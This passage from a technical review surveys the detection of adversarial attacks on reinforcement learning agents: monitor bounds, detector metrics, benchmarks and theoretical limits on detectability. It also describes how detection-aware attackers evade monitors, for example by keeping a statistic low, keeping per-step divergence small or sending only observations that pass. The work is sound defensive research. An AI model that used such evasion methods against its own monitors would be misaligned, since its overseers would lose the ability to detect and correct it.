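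The bound can be very loose when bad events are rare. With $p_0$ = 0.01, α = 0.05 and 1,000 tasks, it permits 133 events beyond the expected 10, although the monitor would raise an alarm by the 27th event at the latest. The bound also measures the excess over $p_0$ rather than over the true clean rate. If the clean rate is 0.10 and the designer sets $p_0$ at 0.225 to be safe, an attacker gains another 12.5 events per 100 tasks.

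Singh ran a live test with language-model agents doing simulated banking tasks and an attacker who knew the monitor's rule and saw its current value. Without monitoring, there were 12.0 security violations per 24 tasks. The mixture monitor reduced this to 3.8 and raised no alarms in 48 runs without an attack. But it stopped 45 of the 48 attacked runs, and the agents completed only 12.2 tasks on average. Violations per completed task fell from 0.50 to 0.31, so much of the improvement came from ending runs early.

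The monitor also needs a trustworthy record of what happened. An attacker who alters a robot's observations could hide a near-collision from a monitor that relies on the same sensors. The count $K_t$ would then stay low while the harm continued.

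## Measuring how well detectors work

Designers can use formulas to predict a detector's delay if they know how its scores are distributed on clean and attacked runs. For a detector built on a neural network, researchers have to measure error rates and delays in experiments. The same detector can look excellent or useless depending on which measure they report.

### What each measure leaves out

The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked case scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. It averages performance over all thresholds, including many that no operator would use. Suppose detector A gives half of the attacked cases higher scores than any clean case, but cannot tell the other half from clean ones. Detector B's scores are normally distributed, and every attack raises them by 0.95 standard deviations. Both detectors have an AUROC of about 0.75, but at a threshold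 that flags 1% of clean cases, A detects about 50% of attacks and B about 8%.

| Detector | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR | FPR at 95% TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 50.5% | 90% |
| B | 0.75 | 8.4% | 76% |

A is the better choice for an operator who can tolerate few false alarms, although B looks better in the last column. Another drawback of the FPR at 95% TPR is that researchers set its threshold using the scores of attacked cases, which an operator does not have in advance.

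Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, depends on how common attacks are in the test set, as the earlier example with one attacked observation in 10,000 showed. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) describes a detector for image classifiers with a TPR of 95.4% at an FPR of 10%, and 57.7% at an FPR of 1%. At an FPR of 10%, its precision falls from 91% when half of all inputs are attacked to 9% when one in 100 is. The paper chooses the threshold with the highest guaranteed accuracy for the whole system. That threshold has an FPR of 10% if attacks could be arbitrarily common, but 1% if at most one input in 100 is attacked.

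Detection delay is the time from the start of an attack to the first alarm, even if the attack didn't cause that alarm. A detector that flags 5% of all steps at random has an average delay of about 20 steps. A short delay is therefore hard to interpret without the false positive rate per step.

To calculate return adjusted for detection, *Illusory Attacks* (2022) measures an attack's damage as the loss in the agent's return, and sets this loss to zero in every episode that the detector flags. The detector applies CUSUM to the prediction errors of Haider and colleagues' ensemble, with an FPR of 3%. Standard computed attacks with a large budget did a lot of damage in four simulated control tasks, but the detector flagged them almost every time, so their adjusted damage was close to zero. This measure shows whether an attacker gains anything once a detector is in place. However, it doesn't distinguish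 an alarm at the first step from one at the last. It also doesn't penalize false alarms, so a detector that flagged every episode would reduce the adjusted damage of any attack to zero.

### Why published figures cannot be ranked

Suppose a detector flags 5% of attacked steps and 0.1% of clean ones, independently of each other. A paper that counts steps would report that the detector misses 95% of attacks. If the paper instead counted episodes of 500 steps, with every step attacked in the attacked episodes, it would report at least one flagged step in nearly every attacked episode and in 39% of clean ones. If the operator waits for three flagged steps before raising an alarm, the detector still catches nearly every attacked episode, and the false positive rate per episode drops to 1.4%.

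Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen report the TPR per observation at an FPR of 1%, while the precision and recall of AD³ count whole episodes. A recall of 1.0 for AD³ and a TPR of 0.7 for the curvature statistic therefore do not show that AD³ is the better detector. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) runs two detectors on 1,000 attacked states to measure how well its attack evades detection. The share they flag is hard to interpret without their FPR at the same threshold, since a detector that flags everything would score 100%.

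Detectors are even harder to compare when researchers tune them on the same attacks they use to report results, as AD³'s designers did. Suppose a researcher tests 20 unrelated settings of a detector that guesses at random, using ten attacked and ten clean episodes. On average, the best setting will classify about 14 of the 20 episodes correctly, so the detector will appear to be 70% accurate.

### OOD-RL-Bench and its two controls

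A shared benchmark avoids these differences by running every detector on the same data. Mittag and colleagues released OOD-RL-Bench in July 2026 and demonstrated it on LunarLander, using one trained DQN policy that lands reliably. They fitted eight detectors to 30 clean trajectories and tested them on nine kinds of disturbance, with 20 episodes of each.

Five of the nine disturbances alter a stored recording of a clean episode by adding noise to the sensor readings, setting some readings to zero, shuffling readings in time, shifting their whole range, or replacing each observation with an earlier one. The other four act on the live simulation. One makes the lander repeat an old engine command, one enlarges all its movements, one enlarges them only when the policy fires the main engine, and one enlarges them gradually.

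Both controls address scores that change during an episode even without a disturbance. A simple evaluation compares scores from before and after the disturbance begins in the same episode. If a detector's scores always rise towards the end, it will seem to detect every disturbance. The null baseline measures this effect by evaluating clean episodes as if a disturbance had begun at step 166. The drift in clean LunarLander runs mentioned earlier came from a detector that measures Lyapunov divergence, the speed at which a trajectory moves away from similar clean ones. Its AUROC on these clean episodes was 0.812. Five other detectors had AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.68.

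Mittag and colleagues also report a correction that subtracts the null AUROC from the raw one and adds 0.5. They base their main results on a more direct control, matched-time comparison, which compares the scores after step 166 with those at the same steps of a clean episode with the same random seed. Under this comparison, the average AUROC of Lyapunov divergence fell from 0.901 to 0.539, and that of the best detector fell from 0.935 to 0.874.

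Matched-time AUROC can still overstate how well a deployed detector would work, because the detector has no clean version of the current episode for comparison. Mittag and colleagues compute the AUROC separately for each episode and then average the results. Suppose clean scores are near 1 in one episode and near 5 in another, and a disturbance always adds 1. The AUROC could be perfect within each episode, although no single threshold would work for both.

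### Results at calibrated thresholds

PEDM, the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model of Haider and colleagues, performed best on average. The time-series detector came second. It summarises a short window of observations with descriptive statistics, such as averages and ranges, and compares them with those from clean windows. The next table gives averages over the nine disturbances. The delays are based on each detector's own threshold, set on clean data, and an episode without an alarm counts as a delay of 334 steps.

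| Detector | AUROC | FPR at 95% TPR | Delay, steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.874 | 38% | 272 |
| Time-series features | 0.839 | 38% | 49 |
| Kernel density | 0.730 | 61% | 163 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 64% | 132 |
| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 67% | 130 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 74% | 109 |
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.539 | 74% | 262 |
| CUSUM | 0.495 | 81% | 146 |

PEDM ranked disturbed steps above clean ones fairly well and had the best AUROC, but it also had the longest delay. Its threshold was the largest score on held-out clean data, and few disturbed steps exceeded it, so in most episodes PEDM raised an alarm very late or never.

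The results also varied widely between disturbances. The next table shows the detector with the highest AUROC for each one.

| Disturbance | Best detector | AUROC | FPR at 95% TPR | Delay, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 |
| Readings set to zero | Time-series features | 0.998 | 0% | 0.9 |
| Readings shuffled in time | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0% | 0 |
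| Shifted range | Kernel density | 0.997 | 0.6% | 0 |
| Enlarged movements | PEDM | 0.927 | 17% | 297 |
| Repeated engine command | Kernel density | 0.919 | 51% | 45 |
| Gradually enlarged movements | PEDM | 0.869 | 49% | 326 |
| Delayed observations | PEDM | 0.697 | 85% | 323 |
| Movements enlarged with main engine | PEDM | 0.636 | 88% | 334 |

AUROC is almost the same for enlarged movements and repeated engine commands, but catching 95% of disturbed steps produces three times as many false alarms for repeated commands. In the last row, PEDM raised no alarms in any of the 20 episodes.

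The scores also depend on how strong each disturbance is. The 0.927 for enlarged movements comes from making each movement 2.2 times its normal size. At 1.15 times, PEDM's AUROC was only 0.608.

CUSUM did no better than chance, even though several of the disturbances are sustained shifts, which it should detect well. Mittag and colleagues say little about why, beyond attributing the main departures from their expectations to calibration and to scores that change over time. A likely reason is that the detector sums the deviations of the sensor readings from a fixed clean average. A lander descends and then rests on the ground, so its readings stay above or below that average for long stretches of a clean run, and the sum grows without any disturbance. CUSUM theory assumes that scores stay near their clean mean until an attack begins, which is more realistic for prediction errors than for raw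 readings.

*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, a follow-up by the same researchers, reports results that fit this explanation. CUSUM's AUROC was between 0.860 and 0.884 for three simulated walking and running robots, whose movements repeat, but only 0.637 in LunarLander. When the disturbance shuffled the order of LunarLander's readings, the AUROC fell to 0.390, which means disturbed episodes usually scored lower than clean ones. Shuffling probably breaks up the long stretches that make the clean sum grow.

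### More environments and policies

The follow-up, published in November 2026, tests fifteen detectors in six environments, with ten separately trained policies in each, instead of using only one environment and one policy. The researchers chose the strength of each disturbance before seeing any detector's results, and only four disturbances met their criteria in every environment: sensor noise, readings set to zero, a shifted range and a stuck actuator. PEDM's new average AUROC therefore leaves out delayed observations and most of the other hard cases, so its value of 0.917 is not directly comparable with the earlier 0.874.

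PEDM's average delay was 12.5 steps instead of 272, probably mainly because the threshold was now the 95th percentile of clean scores. At that threshold, PEDM also flags about one clean step in 20, so some of the apparent speed comes from false alarms.

The follow-up also shows how much the controls matter. In a pilot with one policy and comparisons within episodes, giving a transition model the agent's action seemed to raise its AUROC by 0.09. With ten policies and matched-time comparison, the gain was 0.010. When the researchers compared later scores with earlier ones in episodes with no disturbance, eight of the fifteen detectors, including PEDM, appeared to detect one.

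The researchers' own detector had the highest average AUROC, 0.958. It compares forward and reversed transitions, as described earlier, but a version with only the forward model did about as well and raised alarms two steps sooner. Much of the advantage came from simpler choices. Averaging scores over 20 steps raised the AUROC by 0.040, and using a separate clean baseline for each time step raised it by 0.009 and shortened the detection delay by 16 steps.

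Neither study tests attacks, since none of the disturbances is optimised against the policy. The results therefore measure how well the detectors find faults. A shift of the whole range is also much larger than a typical adversarial perturbation, and a detector that finds it immediately may miss a small change chosen for its effect on the agent. OOD-RL-Bench alters observations in stored recordings, so the policy never receives the altered observations. A real attack changes the agent's actions and therefore the states it reaches, which may give the detector more evidence. Delayed observations may also give it more evidence if the policy receives them, since a lander that reacts late will probably start to swing.

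### DEXTER and noise that persists over time

Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, criticised earlier benchmarks for using only noise that is independent from step to step, or changes that stay constant. Dust on a camera lens, for example, causes related errors in many successive images. In their tests, the agent learns with independent noise in its observations. At a random step of a test episode, the noise $Y_t$ begins to depend on its previous value,

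$$Y_t = \phi\,Y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is fresh random noise. In other versions the noise depends on its value two steps earlier, or disturbs the true state. The overall size of the noise is meant to stay the same, so a detector has to notice the change in its pattern.

The DEXTER detector takes the last ten observations and computes many statistics for each sensor, such as the median, the number of peaks and the correlation between successive values. An isolation forest then scores these statistics. It repeatedly splits the data at random values and treats points that end up alone after few splits as unusual. DEXTER averages the scores over all sensors, and a second version, DEXTER+C, adds them up with CUSUM.

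With correlated observation noise in CartPole, DEXTER had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.93, compared with 0.51 to 0.62 for PEDM. DEXTER+C raised an alarm after 13 to 23 steps on average, and PEDM with CUSUM after 79 to 199. PEDM's poor performance is understandable because a single noisy observation looks the same whether or not the noise is correlated. PEDM did better on severe changes to CartPole's physics or to the agent's actions, with an AUROC of 0.90 to 1.00, compared with 0.55 to 0.71 for DEXTER.

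DEXTER's results were suspiciously uniform across ten minor changes in CartPole and Reacher, a simulated robot arm. Its AUROC was always between 0.71 and 0.76, and DEXTER+C always took between 42 and 54 steps to detect them. Scores that rise with time, whether or not anything has changed, could produce this pattern, and the study has no matched-time control to rule this out. However, the follow-up to OOD-RL-Bench found no such drift for DEXTER in its own six environments.

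Nasvytis and colleagues set DEXTER+C's threshold so that 1% of clean episodes should trigger an alarm. In their published algorithm, however, the running sum of scores can fall below zero during calibration, but in use it resets to zero whenever it would become negative. Resets can only raise the sum, so the true false alarm rate would be higher, about 2% in long episodes if the scores are independent.

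In the follow-up, DEXTER's average AUROC was 0.905, slightly below PEDM's. For delayed observations in LunarLander, its AUROC was 0.508, no better than chance. The average detection delay was 46 steps for DEXTER and 132 for DEXTER+C, but this difference does not show that CUSUM slowed detection, because DEXTER+C had a far stricter limit on false alarms. Its threshold allowed them in about 5% of clean episodes, while DEXTER's allowed them on 5% of clean steps.

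### Benchmarks with computed attacks

*RoAd-RL*, a benchmark released in June 2026, includes attacks computed from the policy's gradient. It tests three of them, in combination with several defences, on agents in LunarLander and a highway driving task. One defence is a detector that compares each observation with recent ones and replaces a flagged observation with the last one it accepted. The benchmark measures only the agent's return, averaged over a range of perturbation budgets and scaled so that 1 is the return without attack or defence.

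With the detector, the DQN agent's score in LunarLander under the one-step attack fell from 0.793 to −2.018. Its scores under the other two attacks were almost the same, at −2.019 and −2.027, which suggests that the defence lowered the score and the attacks had little effect. The detector probably flagged many ordinary observations, so the lander had to steer using outdated readings. In the driving task, the same detector barely affected a DQN agent, which scored 0.979, but lowered another agent's score from about 1.00 to between 0.15 and 0.17.

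The return reflects harm from false alarms that a detection rate would not capture, but it does not show how often the detector was wrong. *RoAd-RL* and OOD-RL-Bench could complement each other. Both use a DQN agent in LunarLander, and researchers can add new disturbances to OOD-RL-Bench without changing its core code. They could therefore add *RoAd-RL*'s attacks and measure false positive rates and detection delays under those attacks, provided that the policy also acts on the altered observations.

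## What attackers who know the test can hide

Most published detection rates come from attacks designed only to do damage. A detection-aware attacker knows the test statistic and also tries to keep it looking normal. In 2023, Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen designed such attacks against their own curvature statistic.

### Attacks adjusted to the curvature statistic

The first attack used an approach that other researchers had already used to defeat the odds-ratio test in image classification, and it also defeated the test in six Atari games. At a threshold that flagged 1% of clean observations, the odds-ratio test flagged between 0.6% and 1.6% of attacked ones, which is about as good as guessing. The second-order curvature statistic still detected 86.3% to 98.8% of attacked observations.

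Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen then adapted the Carlini and Wagner attack to each of their two statistics, which reduced detection much more. The table gives the TPR per observation at an FPR of 1%.

| Game | Second-order, ordinary attack | Second-order, adjusted attack | First-order, ordinary attack | First-order, adjusted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riverraid | 0.910 | 0.650 | 0.695 | 0.346 |
| RoadRunner | 0.988 | 0.849 | 0.594 | 0.348 |
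| Alien | 0.945 | 0.445 | 0.642 | 0.351 |
| Seaquest | 0.723 | 0.381 | 0.516 | 0.193 |
| Boxing | 0.856 | 0.710 | 0.785 | 0.621 |
| Pong | 0.850 | 0.712 | 0.494 | 0.325 |
| Robotank | 0.713 | 0.657 | 0.119 | 0.097 |

For these figures, Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen considered only attacks that kept at least 90% of their impact on the agent's performance. In their search, perturbations that were harder to detect also changed the agent's action less often. They conclude that there is a fundamental trade-off between misleading the policy and keeping the statistic low. As further support, they cite Proposition 3.4, which links a successful attack to a high statistic.

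The proposition covers only an attacker who weighs success against distance from the true observation. A detection-aware attacker also tries to avoid detection, and may choose an observation to which the proof does not apply. The search for stronger attacks is inconclusive too, because a detection rate measured under one attack is only an upper limit on the rate under the best attack. In Seaquest, the first adjusted attack left the TPR at 0.955 and the second reduced it to 0.381. In three of the six games, the first was easier to detect than the ordinary Carlini and Wagner attack. The detector would have seemed almost immune if testing had stopped after the first adjusted attack, and a third might lower the rates again.

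The statistic is also hard to optimise against because it contains a sign function, whose derivative is zero almost everywhere. This hinders attackers who search by gradient, but it doesn't rule out perturbations that evade the test. The results show that evading the statistic takes effort and reduces the damage an attacker can do, but not how much damage a better attacker would have to give up, or how far the TPR would fall if an attacker gave up 30% of the damage instead of 10%.

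The per-observation TPR may also overstate the protection. In Seaquest, 62% of the altered observations passed the test. An attacker who can run the detector could send only those and leave the other frames unaltered. The alarm rate would be no higher than on a clean run.

### A limit on every detector

Some attacks are hard to detect with any statistic. A detector of any design divides the possible data into a set *A* that it flags and a remainder that it passes. If *P* is the distribution of clean data and *Q* that of attacked data, the FPR is *P(A)* and the TPR is *Q(A)*. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for any set, so

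$$\text{TPR} - \text{FPR} \;\le\; d_{TV}(P,Q) \;\le\; \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P)}.$$

The second step uses Pinsker's inequality to bound the gap between the TPR and the FPR. If the divergence is 0.02, the gap is at most 10 percentage points, so a detector with an FPR of 1% has a TPR of at most 11%.

The real limit at such a low FPR is stricter. An alarm is a yes-or-no outcome computed from the data, and no computation can increase the KL divergence. The divergence between an alarm with probability TPR and one with probability FPR is therefore also at most 0.02, which limits the TPR to about 3.6% at an FPR of 1%.

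Pinsker's inequality is useless once the divergence reaches 2, because its upper bound on the gap is then at least 1, and the gap can never exceed 1. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) also gives the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, which bounds the gap by $\sqrt{1-\exp(-D_{\mathrm{KL}})}$. At a divergence of 2, this bound is 0.93, so some errors are still unavoidable.

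A particular detector can fall far short of these limits. Pong can draw only a tiny fraction of all possible grey images, and a small perturbation almost always produces an image that the game never draws. The total variation distance is then close to 1, and a detector with a list of every possible frame would catch nearly every attack. The data therefore contain evidence of the Pong attacks that the curvature statistic fails to capture. Such a list is infeasible for a street camera, because noise and the variety of scenes make far more images possible.

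### How divergence adds up over an episode

The divergences add over independent steps. If each attacked step contributes 0.0002, the total after 100 steps is 0.02, and by Pinsker's inequality the gap between TPR and FPR is at most 0.1. After 10,000 steps the total is 2, and the inequality no longer rules out near-perfect detection.

The steps of an episode are not independent, but a similar sum holds. If $h_t$ is everything the agent has observed and done before step *t*, then

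$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_Q\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q(o_t \mid h_t)\,\|\,P(o_t \mid h_t)\big)\Big].$$

The sum has no terms for the agent's actions because the agent chooses them from its history by the same rule whether or not there is an attack. A detector that uses only the actions, such as AD³, therefore cannot detect an attack that is undetectable from the full sequence of observations. Teammates with their own sensors can detect such an attack because their observations are not part of this sum.

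An attacker who wants to remain hidden for a long time has to keep the divergence at each step small. In the earlier examples, the vehicle's prediction errors have a standard deviation of 2 centimetres. Shifting them by δ standard deviations produces a divergence of δ²/2 per step. To keep the total at 0.02 over 1,000 steps, the attacker can shift each error by only 0.0063 standard deviations, or about 0.13 millimetres. The vehicle ends up 13 centimetres from its reported position, compared with 10 metres for a drift of 1 centimetre per step. With the same total divergence over 10,000 steps, the gap could reach 40 centimetres. The hidden error grows with the square root of the number of steps, much like the excess of bad events in Singh's bound.

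This calculation assumes that the designer knows the clean distribution exactly. *Q-TRACE* (2026), a study of attack detection in quantum key distribution (a way of sharing encryption keys with pulses of light), drops that assumption. An honest link has an unknown parameter, so the paper measures the divergence from the attacked data to their closest honest explanation. Likewise, if a crosswind can push the vehicle sideways by a centimetre per step, a false drift of that size may have an honest explanation, in which case its divergence is zero. According to *Q-TRACE*, no monitor of the same data can detect attacks with zero divergence, and operators have to exclude them by other means, such as optical isolation and power monitoring for quantum links.

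### A harmful attack with zero divergence

An attack can harm the agent even when the divergence between normal and attacked observations is zero. Suppose an agent sees the result of a fair coin toss, names the side and earns 1 if it is right. Without an attack, it earns 1 every time. Now an attacker replaces each observation with the result of another fair toss. Any sequence of *n* observed results still has probability 1/2ⁿ, so the observations have the same distribution as before, and no test on them can detect the attack better than guessing. But the agent is now right only half the time, and its average return falls from 1 to 0.5.

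The operator can detect the attack by also recording the true rewards. The agent never earned zero on a clean run, so the first reward of zero proves that something is wrong. The chance that ten attacked rounds pass without a zero reward is 1 in 1,024. The rewards don't help if they arrive long after the damage, if the attacker can alter them too, or if the agent calculates them from the same false observations.

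Attackers have less freedom in more realistic tasks, but they can still often evade detection. *Illusory Attacks* reported in 2024 that a CUSUM detector with a false positive rate of 3% rarely flagged attacks that kept the divergence small. The detector did not monitor the reward in these experiments.

### Attackers who see the data first

The attacker in the coin example can do more damage by looking at the coin and always reporting the opposite side. The observed results are still distributed like fair tosses, so the divergence is still zero, but the agent is wrong every time and earns nothing.

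Mendelson, Paouris and Vershynin (2024), in *Can we spot a fake?*, studied how much an attacker gains by seeing the data first. The clean data are *n* independent standard normal values, which together form a point in *n*-dimensional space. An "insider" sees the point and then moves it, while an "outsider" must choose the move in advance. In the simplest version, the insider must move the point by at least *r*, because otherwise the best way to avoid detection would be to do nothing. The detectability radius is the largest *r* at which no test can keep both the FPR and the share of missed fakes at 10% or less.

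For the insider, this radius is about 2√*n*. A point of *n* standard normal values lies about √*n* from the origin, so an insider who can move it by 2√*n* can reverse the sign of every value. The normal distribution is symmetric, so the reversed data have the same distribution as clean data. A much longer move must end farther from the origin than clean points lie, so a test of the distance from the origin detects it.

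The insider goes from nearly undetectable to easily detected within a narrow range of distances around the radius, which is about 200 for 10,000 values. If the insider has to move the point by 194, no test's TPR can exceed its FPR by more than about one percentage point. At 206, the distance test keeps both error rates at about 1%. An outsider who picks a direction at random is much easier to catch, because a test can detect moves as small as about 19. With 100 values, these detectable distances fall to about 20 for the insider and 6.5 for the outsider.

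Whether an insider can avoid detection depends on which changes they can make as well as how large those changes are. If the insider can change at most *s* of the *n* values, Mendelson and colleagues show that the radius shrinks to $\sqrt{s\log(en/s)}$, up to a constant factor. *Detecting adversarial attacks on random samples* (2024) considers an insider who either moves a value by a fixed amount or leaves it alone, and derives precise thresholds for when detection becomes impossible.

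Moves of a fixed size can leave a trace of their own. Huang (2026), in *Focused Width in Adversarial Fake Detection*, analyses an insider who must move every value by exactly *r*, up or down. The test adds up a periodic function of the values:

$$F(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{n}\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi x_j}{r}\right).$$

Each move shifts the cosine by half a period, so its sign reverses no matter which direction the attacker chose. The sum is usually positive on clean data, so it is usually negative on altered data. With 10,000 values, both error rates are at most 10% if *r* is at least 1.13 standard deviations.

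Huang used this test to disprove a conjecture by Mendelson and colleagues. They had proposed that the radius depends only on the focused width, their measure of how many directions a tester must check so that every permitted move shows up along at least one of them. Huang proved that for moves of a fixed size, the focused width overestimates the radius by a factor that grows with *n*, because the periodic test finds patterns that no check along straight lines would find.

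The one-step gradient attack resembles this case, since it usually changes each pixel by exactly ε. But the periodic test needs large changes. For a change of half a standard deviation, Huang's guarantee requires about 6 × 10¹⁷ normally distributed values. An attacker can also remove the pattern altogether by varying the size of the changes.

Attackers in reinforcement learning are usually insiders, since they see the true observation before they alter it. They have less freedom than the insiders in these theorems, because they must send each observation before they see the next one and, as in the maze example, keep the sequence consistent. These papers measure only whether an attacker can stay hidden, not whether the hidden change does harm. In the coin example the change does the greatest possible harm, but a policy that treats a scene and its mirror image alike might lose nothing when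 an attacker swaps them.

### Bellman deviation detection

An attacker who replaces the observations entirely needs a model of the environment to produce believable ones. Rani and Franceschetti (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, look for errors in the attacker's model. Their attacker first eavesdrops on the system to learn how it behaves, then takes control of it and sends the agent invented states, with no perturbation budget limiting how far these differ from the real ones.

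The agent has no model of its own. It has only learned an estimate $\hat Q(s,a)$ of the return it can expect after taking action *a* in state *s*. At each step the detector computes the Bellman deviation,

$$d = \hat Q(s,a) - r - \gamma \max_{a'} \hat Q(s',a'),$$

where *r* is the reward and *s′* the next state. If the agent expected 10, received 1 and arrived in a state worth 9.5, the deviation with γ = 0.9 is 10 − 1 − 8.55, or 0.45. A single deviation is mostly chance, so the detector averages the deviations separately for each state and action.

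If the agent's estimates were perfect, every average would tend to zero on clean data. If they are wrong by at most ε, the first term contributes an error of at most ε and the last term at most γε. The detector therefore raises an alarm when the absolute value of any average exceeds (1 + γ)ε. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, the threshold is 0.095.

Under attack, the invented states follow the attacker's estimated probabilities $\hat p$ instead of the true ones *p*. This adds to the average for each state and action the term

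$$\sum_{s'} \big[p(s') - \hat p(s')\big]\big[r(s') + \gamma V(s')\big],$$

where *V(s′)* is the true value of the next state and *r(s′)* the reward for reaching it. Rani and Franceschetti call the smallest size of this term, over all states and actions, the minimum value drift. The agent's own error can partly cancel the drift, so they require the drift to be more than twice the threshold, or 0.19 in the example. They call this the information advantage condition, because it holds only if the agent's errors are small compared with the attacker's.

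Suppose an action leads with equal probability to two states worth 10 and 8, including the reward. An attacker who believes the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4 creates a drift of 0.2, just enough to guarantee detection. If the attacker believes they are 0.55 and 0.45, the drift is 0.1 and detection is not guaranteed. If both states were worth 10, the drift would be zero however wrong the attacker was, because the detector compares the states' values, not the states.

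Rani and Franceschetti prove that the condition is enough to guarantee detection without false alarms in the long run. They also call it necessary, which is true only in the worst case. The detector needs just one average to exceed the threshold, so it can catch an attacker who models most of the system perfectly and makes a large error in one place that the agent often visits.

The agent also needs an estimate of its own error. If it doubles that estimate to be safe, the required drift doubles to 0.38. This estimate is still easier to get than the one an earlier version required. *Secure Reinforcement Learning And The Detection Of Man-In-The-Middle Attacks* (Rani, 2023) set the threshold partly from an estimate of the attacker's error, which a defender would rarely have.

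### Which rewards the agent sees

The Bellman deviation includes the reward, but it does not provide the second channel that reveals the attack on the coin, because Rani and Franceschetti's analysis uses the reward for the invented transition rather than the reward the real system produces. In the coin example, the agent would name the false result and the detector would record a reward of 1. The attacker's model of a fair coin is perfect, so the drift is zero.

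In the 2023 version, the expected reward depended only on the current state and action, so the attacker's modelling errors did not affect it. The 2026 version lets it depend on the next state too, so an attacker who invents the wrong next states gets the average reward wrong. An agent that received the real system's rewards would have much stronger evidence, because even an attacker with a perfect model could hardly drive the system to disaster without changing those rewards.

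### Learning times and intermittent attacks

The information advantage condition leads to a race between two learners. After observing *t_b* steps, the attacker's modelling error is roughly proportional to 1/√*t_b*. The error in the agent's estimates shrinks in the same way with its own training time. To keep its advantage, the agent therefore needs a training time proportional to

$$t_b\,\frac{(1+\gamma)^2}{(1-\gamma)^3}.$$

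Doubling the time the attacker watches doubles the training the agent needs. Raising the discount factor γ from 0.4 to 0.9 multiplies the required training by about 400, and raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by another factor of 1,100.

Rani and Franceschetti also state that no detection algorithm can do better than this proportional growth. Their proof assumes that reliable detection requires the information advantage condition, which they derived for their own detector. The proof therefore applies only to tests of this kind and does not rule out a faster test that, for example, directly compares the reported states with a model of the environment.

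In the small simulations, an agent moves at random along a line of 11 positions and earns more the closer it is to the centre, with γ = 0.4. In the first experiment, the agent trained for 5,000 steps and the attacker for 1,000, and the largest average exceeded the threshold only under attack. Rani and Franceschetti then varied both training times and ran 1,000 trials for each combination. A straight line separated the combinations with high detection rates from those with low rates, as the theory predicts.

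An attacker who is active only part of the time dilutes the drift. If the attack affects a share ν of the steps, the drift multiplied by ν must exceed twice the threshold for detection. At ν = 0.25, the required drift in the example rises from 0.19 to 0.76. The formula uses the same share for every state and action, but an attacker could concentrate on the ones they model best.

Clean steps before a late attack dilute these averages too. The guarantee still holds in the long run, but detection may come too late. Suppose the drift is 0.38 and the agent's own error offsets as much of it as possible. After 10,000 clean visits to a state and action, the average does not reach the threshold until the attacker has falsified another 10,000 visits. Even without a late start, the averages need time to settle. If individual deviations have a standard deviation of 1, reducing the random error of an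 average to 0.01 takes 10,000 visits, and the detector needs that many for every state and action it relies on. Rani and Franceschetti allow for rewards with infinite variance, for which averages can settle even more slowly, and they give no limit on the detection delay.

### Secret signals and detectors trained against an attacker

An attacker with a perfect model creates no drift. The agent can still expose such an attacker by watermarking, which means adding a small, secret random signal to its actions. The real system responds to the signal, but observations that the attacker recorded earlier or invented without seeing the actions do not. Rani points out that an attacker who knows the system perfectly and also sees the actions would be undetectable, because they could calculate the correct response. Watermarking also makes the agent's actions slightly worse on clean runs.

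A designer can also build the detector to handle an attacker who adapts to it. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing* (2026) treats detection as a game between an attacker who falsifies travel times on a road network and a defender who decides at each step whether to raise an alarm. The defender loses points for every vehicle still on the road and for every false alarm. Each side uses reinforcement learning to respond to the strategies the other has developed so far, so the detector does not depend on one fixed set of attacks.

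The defender sees the same falsified travel times as the vehicles, so the limit set by total variation distance still applies. The method also relies on strong attacks being found during training. If training finds only weak ones, the detector will look better than it is, as may have happened with the curvature statistic.
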